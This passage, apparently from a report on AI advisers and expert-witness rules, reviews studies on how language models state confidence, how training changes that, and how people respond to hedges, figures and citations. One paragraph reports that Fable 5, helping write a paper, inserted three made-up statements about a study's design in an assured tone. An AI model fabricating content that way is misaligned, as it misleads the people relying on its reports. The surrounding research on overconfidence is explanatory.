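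For GPT-5, the average difference was 0.11 on similar questions and 0.26 on other sets, so a user who learned what its "probably" meant in one subject could be badly misled in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed steadier, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its internal confidence was much the same whichever phrase it used. Its confidence was therefore easy to predict, but users could learn almost nothing from its choice of phrase.

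Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly consistent order across subjects. Much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan removed unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, an open model. Users of models like these should probably pay attention to whether a statement is hedged, but not read much into the difference between "likely" and "possibly".

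### Training models to report confidence

Instructions to express uncertainty work only when someone includes them, so several teams have tried to train models to do so by default. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each training question, added a hedge to each answer based on how many of the others agreed with it, and trained the model on the result. This raised the score of OLMo2 13B, a small open model, from 0.52 to 0.78 on the 0-to-1 scale for how well a model's words match its internal confidence. The model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of general-knowledge questions. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

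The training taught the model to report its internal confidence, which may itself be mistaken, so the model could still be confidently wrong. It also led the model to offer answers it rated as unlikely, where a person would just say "I don't know". When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, for example, the model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley had. It labelled more than half of its answers on the original question set "impossible" or "almost impossible".

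Steyvers and colleagues added a step that uses known answers. For example, if GPT-4.1-mini's answers were right 60 percent of the time when all ten samples agreed, the target confidence for such answers in training would be 60 percent. After the model was trained on school mathematics, its calibration error on new mathematics questions fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Across the subjects it trained on, the model improved at judging its answers but not at answering the questions.

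When the team skipped the step with known answers, calibration was much worse but discrimination was about the same. On a set of academic questions, the calibration error rose from 0.05 to 0.31, while the AUC fell only from 0.68 to 0.65. Agreement between samples is thus enough to sort stronger answers from weaker ones, but developers need known answers to assign accurate confidence levels.

The improvement carried over only partly to subjects that weren't in the training. The last column below shows results for a version also trained to choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right.

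| New subject | Measure | Before training | Trained to state a number | Trained on both tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | calibration error | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Medicine | AUC | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Law | calibration error | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Law | AUC | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Common misconceptions | calibration error | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Common misconceptions | AUC | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

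Even after the best training, the model would give a wrong legal answer higher confidence than a right one about a third of the time. On questions about common misconceptions, calibration got worse while discrimination improved, so a developer who checked only one of the two would get the wrong impression. Training on just one task didn't help with the other. A model trained to compare questions was no better at stating its confidence as a number, which suggests that it had learned a narrow routine rather than a general ability to judge its own answers. Llama 3.1 gave broadly similar results, except that training on both tasks made it worse at comparing questions than training on comparison alone.

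Tao and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to hedge, using 200 SimpleQA questions. On an easier set of questions, its AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28. On the remaining SimpleQA questions, its calibration error fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. The training therefore improved calibration least on the questions the model most often got wrong, where users most need a warning.

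*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a reward for reinforcement learning that combines a point for a right answer with a deduction based on the Brier score. One worry is that a model could avoid the deduction by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0 percent confidence, which is perfectly calibrated but useless. If the two parts have equal weight, a model that gives an answer with a chance q of being right, and states q as its confidence, has an expected reward of q − q(1 − q) = q². The expected reward is 0 for a certainly wrong answer, 0.36 for one with a 60 percent chance of being right, and 0.81 for one with a 90 percent chance. The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its confidence honestly. Unlike a penalty with a threshold, this reward doesn't require anyone to decide in advance when the model should abstain.

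### Measurements from 2026

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state a probability for each answer. The questions are private, so models could not have seen them in training. A quarter of them are practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The rest test spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic and recall of specific words in well-known books. Someone who guessed at random and always said 25 percent would get a Brier score of 0.1875.

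| | Brier score | Accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

The volunteer had the lowest calibration error despite getting more questions wrong than many of the models. But the volunteer was one person with internet access and a minute per question, so the comparison is weak evidence about people in general. Calibration error in Anthropic's Opus models fell from 0.191 for version 4.1 to 0.149 for 4.5 and 0.103 for 4.6. Newer models were not always better calibrated, however. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, recent model, did worse than Google's previous generation and was one of five models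 that scored worse than the random guesser.

According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT, Claude and Gemini models released after 2025 also state their confidence more accurately than earlier models when they judge texts written by other models. A verdict can still be wrong even when the model's stated confidence in it is accurate.

Multiple-choice quizzes are very different from professional advice. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) used a task closer to such advice. It gave the leading models of six companies a folder of invented financial documents and 41 questions that required combining facts from several documents. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with those documents mixed in with others. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have since released newer models.

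When given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90 percent confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5 percent, but it was right 83 percent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated. Its answers with at least 90 percent confidence averaged 94.5 percent and were right 95 percent of the time. Applying the formula for calibration error to Sánchez's four confidence bands gives about 0.16 for GPT-5.6-sol and 0.05 for Fable 5. When the relevant documents were buried among others, the errors rose to about 0.19 and 0.10.

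The buried documents also show how useful each model's confidence would be to someone deciding which answers to check. Suppose an analyst checks every answer with a stated confidence below 90 percent and accepts the rest. These counts come from Sánchez's published rates and leave out a few answers that came without a number:

| Model | Answers to check | Errors caught | Errors missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
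| GPT-5.6-sol | 5 of 123 | 4 | 22 |
| Fable 5 | 37 of 118 | 14 | 9 |

The two models were about equally accurate on these questions, at 79 and 78 percent. The analyst would do more checking with Fable 5 but miss less than half as many errors. Fable 5 had used up its search allowance before giving more than half of its answers, which may partly explain why it was less confident.

The exact figures are uncertain. Sánchez works for a company and used a small set of questions, and the automatic marking sometimes rejected right answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Across all six models, 72 percent of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 percent or more. Confident errors were still common after a provisional re-marking, which lowered that share to about half. No model abstained, though the test gave no credit for doing so.

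These results also don't establish how well current models judge their own accuracy in medicine or law. The medical and legal figures from Steyvers and colleagues are for GPT-4.1-mini, which is several generations old, and newer models may do considerably better. They may also do worse in these fields than on quizzes, since the meaning of GPT-5's hedging words varied between sets of questions.

Advice usually contains many separate claims, so a single confidence figure for a whole answer also fails to show which claims are less reliable. Sánchez used Fable 5 to help prepare the paper and received accurate tables of results along with three false statements about the study's design, all in the same assured tone. When challenged, the model admitted that the tables were real but that it had made up the false statements. This is one incident, but Sánchez could not have used a figure of 90 percent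 for the whole reply to tell which parts needed checking.

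## How people respond when an AI adviser hedges

An accurate confidence estimate is useful only if it changes what people do with the answer. Experiments on AI advisers use questions with known correct answers, unlike juror experiments, which use invented trials. Researchers can therefore check whether a hedge makes people reject mainly the AI's wrong answers or reject right and wrong answers alike.

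### What the model knows and what users believe

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how well users can sense a model's confidence from its explanations. In two experiments, 301 Americans each read 40 answers from a language model and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions in ten subjects, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers measured the models' internal confidence from their token probabilities but did not show it to participants. Steyvers's group later trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence.

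The first experiment used each model's ordinary explanations. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. The participants' estimates scored only 0.59 or 0.60, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Steyvers's team calls this difference the *discrimination gap*. They also found a *calibration gap*, meaning that participants' estimates were further from the models' true accuracy than the internal confidence was. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time, and people used to better answers may have expected higher accuracy.

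In the second experiment, GPT-3.5's explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came in three lengths. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People believed the less certain versions less, as they should, but they also believed longer explanations more. The extra words did not help them spot errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

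Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system whose wording followed its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. Both gaps narrowed, but no participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence throughout.

Participants had better beliefs when the wording matched, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They could tell which of the model's answers were doubtful but didn't know enough to choose better ones. They picked the model's answer in 82 percent of cases. When they overruled it, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions.

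Developers have since replaced all three models. But Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that newer models are also overconfident on average, so users still have reason to look for signs of uncertainty.

### Why lower trust is not the goal

A hedge is useful only if it makes people rely less on an AI adviser's wrong answers and no less on its right ones, which researchers call *appropriate reliance*. Adding "I may be wrong" to every answer could easily lower users' trust without achieving this. Measuring appropriate reliance requires knowing how often people follow the adviser when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. A trust rating or an overall rate of agreement can't show whether a hedge works because it doesn't separate these cases.

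Suppose an adviser answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Its hedges lead a user to set aside 20 of those answers and either guess instead (right half the time) or look the questions up (right three quarters of the time).

| Answers the user sets aside | Final score if the user guesses | Final score if the user looks them up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 80 | 80 |
| 20 at random, of which 16 were right | 74 | 79 |
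| the 20 least reliable, of which 10 were right | 80 | 85 |

The user's trust in the adviser is equally low in the last two rows, but only one of the four combinations gives better results than following every answer. Setting an answer aside helps only when the user's alternative is more likely to be right, so hedges need to fall on the answers that are more likely to be wrong, and the user needs a better alternative for those answers. The participants in the Steyvers experiments had no such alternative.

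### "I'm not sure, but..."

In an early experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), people who could look things up did benefit from hedges. The researchers gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople couldn't answer. Some participants saw no AI answers. The others saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had produced in July 2023, half of them wrong. For one group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half opened with a general hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The hedges were placed at random, so they gave no clue to whether an answer was right.

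First-person hedges raised participants' accuracy from 63.9 to 72.8 percent. General hedges raised it to 67.9 percent, but that gain was not statistically significant. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future, although their opinion of its competence and honesty hardly changed. Participants who saw no AI answers and did their own research scored highest, at 74.2 percent.

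An exploratory analysis split the results by whether the AI was right. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who rejects a wrong answer must choose the right one, so the published accuracy figures also give the rates at which people followed the AI:

| Group and type of answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no hedges | 89% | 67% |
| first-person group, unhedged answers | 92% | 56% |
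| first-person group, hedged answers | 89% | 48% |
| general group, unhedged answers | 95% | 67% |
| general group, hedged answers | 83% | 52% |

A hedge placed at random could help because it prompted people to check the answer. In the first-person group, 34 percent said they had searched the internet when the answer was hedged, compared with 23 percent when it wasn't. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so checking was often useful.

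The same hedges might do harm if the adviser were more accurate. If it were right 90 percent of the time and people reacted to each hedge as they did here, a random first-person hedge would lower accuracy on that question by about 2 percentage points, and a random general one by about 9. People might react differently to an adviser they knew was good, but the calculation is a reason not to copy a hedge that worked in a poor system into a much better one.

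### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Research on human advisers may explain why "I'm not sure" put people off the system. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event and then made a forecast. Participants rated confident advisers above those who said they were "not sure". But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes, a numerical probability or a statement that one result was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they tended to prefer the one who gave uncertain advice. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that people disliked it when a seemingly confident adviser added "probably".

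In later studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that people were generally at least as likely to choose an adviser's numerical forecast over their own when it came with a confidence interval as when it didn't. An adviser can therefore sound sure of its analysis while reporting that the outcome is uncertain, for example by saying "seven in ten patients like this recover within a month" instead of "I'm not sure, but I think the patient will recover".

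This is good guidance for anyone who wants people to listen, but these studies measured how much people liked or followed advice, not whether they rejected bad advice. They also used forecasts, where people know certainty is impossible. But a user who asks whether two drugs interact may take "70 percent" to mean the adviser hasn't found out.

The exact words matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer to a trivia question after reading different openings:

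| Opening | Share who relied on the answer |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Almost nobody relied on an answer that opened with "not 100% sure", even though an adviser with 95 percent confidence could truthfully say that. The word "maybe" probably contributed to this result. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the small differences between phrases may be due to chance.

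People also interpret a hedge differently depending on the subject. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent. They took the word to mean a higher probability when it described a severe condition, such as deafness, than when it described an equally common but milder one, such as insomnia. A medical adviser that uses the same word for both would make the severe condition seem more likely than it is.

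### Showing confidence as a number

Numbers avoid that ambiguity, but they haven't reliably improved decisions. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 American graduates without medical jobs eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four of which were right. One group saw no uncertainty figures. Other groups saw a figure for the whole answer, for each step in the reasoning, or for individual words, with the less certain words in darker red. Everyone could open links or search the web.

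| Uncertainty shown for | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 82% | 47% | 66% |
| the whole answer | 77% | 56% | 62% |
| each reasoning step | 82% | 51% | 65% |
| individual words | 88% | 58% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Highlighting individual words made people agree with the model more often overall. Figures for each reasoning step made people less sure of their own answers but also made them check less. They opened links for 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent in the group without figures. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display let people judge the answer's reliability without outside sources. If so, people were relying on the model's assessment of itself instead of an independent check, and GPT-4o mini was often confident when it was wrong.

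The result suggests that more detail about uncertainty is not always better. It is weaker evidence against giving numerical estimates in general, because a well-calibrated model might have produced figures worth following.

### Well-placed and badly placed hedges

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much the placement of hedges matters. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system, GPT-4.1, has to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The person can't see the pieces or the board. In the study, 210 British adults took that person's position and said whether they would accept each of the AI's moves. Only 36 percent of the moves were right.

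| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| the message and a description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| the same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| the same, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| the original message and the board itself | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. Describing the piece helped a lot, even without a hedge, because people could compare the description with what they had asked for. An AI adviser that cites the clause or scan finding behind its conclusion might help users in the same way.

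Hedges on wrong moves brought people close to the results they would have had if they could see the board, with little drop in their acceptance of right moves. No real system could place hedges this well, because the researchers already knew which moves were wrong and hedged about half of them. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, 69 percent of the hedged moves were wrong, hardly better than the 64 percent expected from random placement. People still took these hedges seriously, and acceptance of right moves that carried one fell from 87 to 49 percent. These participants were no better at telling right moves from wrong ones than those who saw descriptions alone, and may have been worse.

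The newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 might not have done much better. Poelitz and colleagues found that the uncertainty of all three models only weakly predicted their errors in the puzzle, with an AUC between 0.55 and 0.66.

The hedges that models add without prompting are an unreliable sign of error. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75 percent of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time, and unhedged ones 40 percent. A user who threw out every hedged answer would therefore lose many right answers and keep most of the wrong ones.

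Hedging some answers may also change how people treat the rest. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges on some answers seemed more careful with the others too. In the puzzle, though, when hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, acceptance of unhedged wrong moves rose from 56 to 62 percent. That increase may be due to chance, but it is what we would expect if people find it reassuring when an answer has no hedge.

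### Physicians and persuasive citations

The participants in these experiments were laypeople or puzzle-solvers. Professionals have their own knowledge, which should make it easier for them to reject a bad answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. The study examined citations instead of hedges, but citations raise the same problem because people use them to decide how much to trust an answer.

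Each physician answered 16 dermatology questions alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The AI's advice led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

Chanda and colleagues measured appropriate reliance only where the advice could change the result. When physicians had started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 64 percent of the time. When they had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their own 65 percent of the time. Both rates would ideally be 100 percent. They depended heavily on what the physician thought of the sources:

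| Physician's view of the sources | Adopted right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| at least one supported the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| none supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Relying on the sources was generally sensible, because the AI was right much more often when they supported its answer. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, most physicians who had been right gave up their correct answer. The numbers in the right-hand column are small, and the researchers did not assign support at random. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to think the sources backed it.

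Expertise therefore helps, but it doesn't protect a professional from a wrong answer that looks well supported. It would take another experiment to learn whether a hedge on such an answer would have made these physicians look again.

### What users have that jurors lack

Unlike jurors, people who use the same AI adviser every week can compare its confidence with how its advice turns out. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin in which a model's stated confidence affected people's beliefs, but the accuracy they observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers. Users could in principle learn to discount an overconfident adviser this way.

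Learning from experience is slow, however. Suppose an adviser always claims 95 percent confidence but is right 85 percent of the time. A user who learns the truth about 20 of its answers will find three errors on average, rather than the one its stated confidence implies. But about one user in six will see no more than one error and have no reason to suspect that the adviser is overconfident. The developer may also replace the model before the user has seen enough answers to judge it.

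Many users get no feedback on the errors that matter most. If an AI adviser wrongly tells a tenant that they have no claim against their landlord, the tenant will probably never sue and never find out. Researchers know little about how people's reliance on AI advice changes in everyday use because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, chat records show what users type next but seldom what they believe or later decide.

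Unlike jurors, users also have no opposing lawyer to point out flaws in what they are told, and a fluent answer can discourage them from looking for flaws themselves. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 93 percent of people without AI answers said they had searched the internet, compared with 19 percent of those who saw answers without hedges.

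## Which court rules could be applied to AI advisers

Users of AI advisers have no opposing lawyer to challenge the advice, so the court rules most worth borrowing are those that someone else can apply for them. The table lists eight candidates.

| Court rule | Version for an AI adviser | Who could enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay within what the method supports | The developer lists the uses it has tested, and the system flags questions outside them | A product regulator, or the hospital or firm that buys the system |
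| Give the error rate | The developer publishes how often the system is wrong on this kind of question | The same regulator or buyer |
| Separate facts, assumptions and opinion | Each answer shows what the user supplied and what the system assumed | Buyers and regulators, through test questions |
| Give the range of expert opinion | Each answer says where qualified people disagree, with sources | Professional bodies |
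| Disclose instructions and interests | The company publishes the substance of its instructions to the system and any payments that could affect the advice | A consumer-protection authority |
| Say when a question is out of scope | The system declines and suggests who could answer | The developer, with checks by a regulator |
| Let others test the method | Outside researchers get access to the product | A regulator, or buyers through their contracts |
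| Compare experts' opinions | A second system answers separately, and the user sees where the two disagree | The hospital or firm that uses them |

### Tested uses and relevant error rates

Medicine offers good evidence on how hard it would be to report a relevant error rate. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took 100 real questions that physicians had sent to specialists and had a panel of physicians rate 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. They scored the advice of 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system.

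An average for medical AI in general would therefore mean little. Even one system's average may not apply to the question at hand. *IatroBench* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 4 to score the harm that models could do by leaving out medical information. On two of its harm reduction scenarios, which call for advice that makes a risky activity less dangerous, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 0.8 and 3.2, with five answers to each.

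Narrower kinds of question have fewer test cases. The 100 cases that Wu and colleagues used cover ten specialties, or about ten cases each. A system that makes severe errors in 26 percent of cases would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of making none in ten cases. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 cases with no severe errors. Developers can honestly report a precise rate for a broad class of questions or a rough rate for a narrow one, and should probably report both.

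They also need to test the product that people use. Wu and colleagues sent most of their questions through a programming interface. When they typed some of the cases into finished products by hand, the scores were lower in every comparison they could make, although the two sets of tests took place at different times.

An error rate is probably more useful to a hospital than to a doctor in the middle of a consultation. Engel and Grgić-Hlača found that people made essentially the same decisions whether or not they were told how inaccurate machine predictions are, but a hospital comparing two products can buy the one with fewer errors.

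Keeping a system within its tested uses is harder. One of Wisconsin's warnings was that Northpointe hadn't developed COMPAS for sentencing, but judges could still use it for that. A list of tested uses only works if someone has the power to refuse other uses. A hospital can do that for its own software, but a general-purpose model will answer almost any question. Wu and colleagues cite a figure that 66 percent of American physicians already use language models.

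### When to decline

Meadow should have told the jury that he was not a statistician. An AI adviser has no single profession to define the limits of its expertise, so its developer has to decide which questions are out of scope, and the system has to detect those questions when users ask them.

Declining too often is also dangerous. More than 80 percent of the severe errors Wu and colleagues found were omissions, in which a system left out something the patient needed. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 percent of the cases, more than following the worst system's advice. If nobody else stepped in, patients would do worse with an adviser that declined every question than with any system tested.

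Declining part of a question is usually better than declining all of it. An adviser can describe the usual treatment for a rash and still say that somebody needs to look at it. A regulator that penalised only wrong answers would encourage refusals, just as the scoring of firearms studies encouraged examiners to answer "inconclusive". The regulator should count both wrong answers and refusals, and publish how often the system declined questions it could have answered.

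### What an answer should disclose

Separating facts from assumptions is probably the easiest rule to adopt. The system can list what the user told it and what else its advice depends on. The list may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but a doctor can still check it against the patient. If the advice assumes healthy kidneys and the patient's are failing, the doctor can see the problem. A buyer can test for this by leaving an important fact out of a question and checking whether the answer mentions that it is missing.

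The rule that experts must report the range of opinion in their field is harder to apply. A language model can easily list several views, but it may misrepresent how widely each is held. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) point out in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* that models tend to reproduce what appears most often in their training text. A treatment that specialists have abandoned could therefore look like the mainstream view if thousands of old web pages recommend it. Sampling the model repeatedly doesn't help, because that measures the model's consistency rather than agreement among experts. A system that cites current guidelines has a better basis for describing expert opinion, and professional bodies could maintain summaries of unresolved disputes for it to use. They would have to decide which views to include, because listing a fringe opinion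 beside the mainstream one can make the profession look evenly divided.

Expert witnesses in English courts must report the substance of their instructions. AI advisers also receive instructions that users don't see, because the company running the service can place a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions, before every question. If an insurer told its assistant to suggest the cheapest treatment first, patients would want to know. They couldn't rely on the assistant to tell them, because the insurer could use the same prompt to forbid disclosure, and the model normally has no information about the insurer's contracts.

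So the company has to make the disclosure. It may object that rivals would copy its prompt, but under the English rule it would have to publish only the substance of its instructions. A more serious gap is that this disclosure wouldn't cover training, which also shapes advice. If the people who rated a model's answers preferred one brand of drug, the model could learn to favor that brand without any written instruction to do so. Researchers could detect the preference only by asking the model many questions in which the brands were equally suitable.

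### Outside tests and second opinions

Outside tests are worth little if the developer has trained the system on the answers. Wu and colleagues kept some of their cases private to prevent this, and had two models learn the public cases to check that the precaution worked. Both models scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the main study showed that pattern.

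The main expense is expert time. The panel gave 12,747 ratings, which can be reused to score new models, but every new kind of question needs more. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes using a "jury" of language models to judge whether medical answers are harmful. The jury could mark thousands of answers cheaply, but it would miss any mistake its members shared with the system they were marking, so physicians would still have to check a sample.

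Shared mistakes also limit the value of a second opinion. Systems trained on much the same text don't make mistakes independently, so multiplying their error rates to estimate how often both will be wrong would repeat Meadow's error. Suppose two systems are each wrong on 10 percent of questions. Multiplying gives 1 percent, but if one repeats the other's mistakes half the time, they will give the same wrong answer to 5 percent of the questions, and comparing their answers will expose only half of each system's errors.

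Consulting a second AI system is still useful, and much cheaper than hiring a second specialist. Wu and colleagues found that general-purpose models gave better advice when AI systems worked together. For the second opinion to be independent, each system should answer before it sees the other's advice, unlike the second examiners Hamby described in firearms casework.

A list of disagreements could also show where the AI system and the doctor differ. In a randomised trial by the same team, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They had no AI for two of the cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for two, and any tool they liked for the other two. Access to AI improved their plans, but they often left out good suggestions from the model, and they scored below many AI systems working alone. Wu and colleagues write that adding those suggestions would have produced better plans than either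 the physicians' or the model's. That conclusion relies on hindsight, because real doctors would have to tell the good suggestions from the bad ones. With a short list of differences, a doctor who left out a suggestion would at least do so deliberately.

### One medical question, answered twice

Suppose a doctor asks an AI adviser what to prescribe for a 72-year-old woman with two days of pain on urinating and no fever. A typical confident answer would be "This is an uncomplicated urinary tract infection. Start nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice daily for five days."

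That may well be right. (The example is invented, but this prescription is among the options that physicians rated for Wu and colleagues.) However, nitrofurantoin works less well and is riskier in people with poor kidney function, which is common at 72, and the doctor hasn't mentioned her kidneys. Here is the same advice redrafted under the eight rules:

| Rule | Redrafted answer | Could the system truthfully supply it? |
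| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts, assumptions and opinion | "Probably a bladder infection. Nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice daily for five days is reasonable if her kidneys work well enough. You gave no kidney result. This also assumes no drug allergy, back pain or catheter." | Yes |
| Range of opinion | "Doctors differ on how poor kidney function must be to rule this drug out." | Partly. It can cite guidelines, but it doesn't know how many doctors hold each view. |
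| Scope | "This advice does not take account of an examination or of antibiotic resistance in your area." | Yes |
| Tested use | "The developer has tested this version on questions about urinary infections." | Only if the developer has done so and supplied the record |
| Error rate | "In those tests, ... percent of answers contained a potentially severe error." | No, unless someone has measured it. A model that filled the gap itself would be inventing evidence. |
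| Outside testing | "Independent researchers have published their own results." | Only if they have |
| Instructions and interests | "The hospital's instructions favour drugs on its approved list. The developer takes no money from drug companies." | It could report the instructions if the hospital allowed it. The developer would have to supply the statement about money. |
| Second opinion | "A second system, which had not seen this answer, would also send a urine sample for culture." | Only if someone runs a second system |

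No doctor will read all this before every prescription, and people tend to believe longer explanations more, whether or not the explanations are right. The screen could show two sentences, giving the prescription and the kidney result to check first, with the rest a click away. The note about her kidneys is probably the most useful change, because it gives the doctor something specific to check and the system can add it on its own.

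### No oath, no judge and no cross-examination

A language model can't take an oath, lose a licence or go to prison. But the threat of contempt proceedings doesn't stop experts from being sincerely overconfident either. The people who can respond to a penalty over an AI adviser's advice work at the company that trains it, and they can correct a fault for every user at once.

Much of the responsibility now falls on doctors. Wu and colleagues note that developers expect doctors to review and take responsibility for every output, even though models can't reliably flag the uncertain ones. It would be fairer to hold developers responsible for what only they can know, such as test results and payments, and doctors for the facts about the patient.

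The lack of a judge is a harder problem for consumers. A hospital can vet an adviser before its doctors use it, but nobody does this for a person at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four older models gave unsafe answers to between 5 and 13 percent of 222 patient questions.

Consumers usually get a disclaimer. Wachter and colleagues collected several, including Google's notice that its chatbot Gemini "may display inaccurate info". Users see the same words whether the answer is right or wrong, a fault Wisconsin's warnings shared. A regulator could do some gatekeeping by testing popular chatbots on common questions and publishing the results. Listing the assumptions behind an answer would also help consumers who have no gatekeeper, but less than it helps doctors, since many patients can't check an assumption about how well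 their kidneys work.

Users can cross-examine a chatbot themselves, but they rarely do so at length. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, physicians who used the AI averaged 1.8 exchanges with it per case, and those who sent more messages did no better.

The best reply to the lack of cross-examination is that researchers can question a model thousands of times without it remembering its earlier answers, which nobody can do with a witness. Physicians working with Wu's team created 1,000 variants of the 100 cases by changing details that didn't affect the right treatment. Cross-examiners similarly rephrase a question to see whether the answer changes. Every model did worse on the variants, so irrelevant details were affecting the advice. The tools that searched medical sources held up better than the general-purpose models.

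Users can also learn more about a model from test results than a court can learn about a witness. The average result for firearms examiners may not apply to the examiner in a given trial, but everyone who uses the same version of a model with the same instructions as in the tests is using the adviser that was tested. Users lose this advantage if the company changes the model or its instructions without repeating the tests.

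Testing can't fully replace cross-examination. It might show that an adviser overlooks kidney disease in one case in ten, but a cross-examiner would ask about the kidneys of the patient in question. Wu's tests also used specialists' opinions as the right answers, so they couldn't expose a mistake that the specialists shared.

### Proposals from lawyers and researchers

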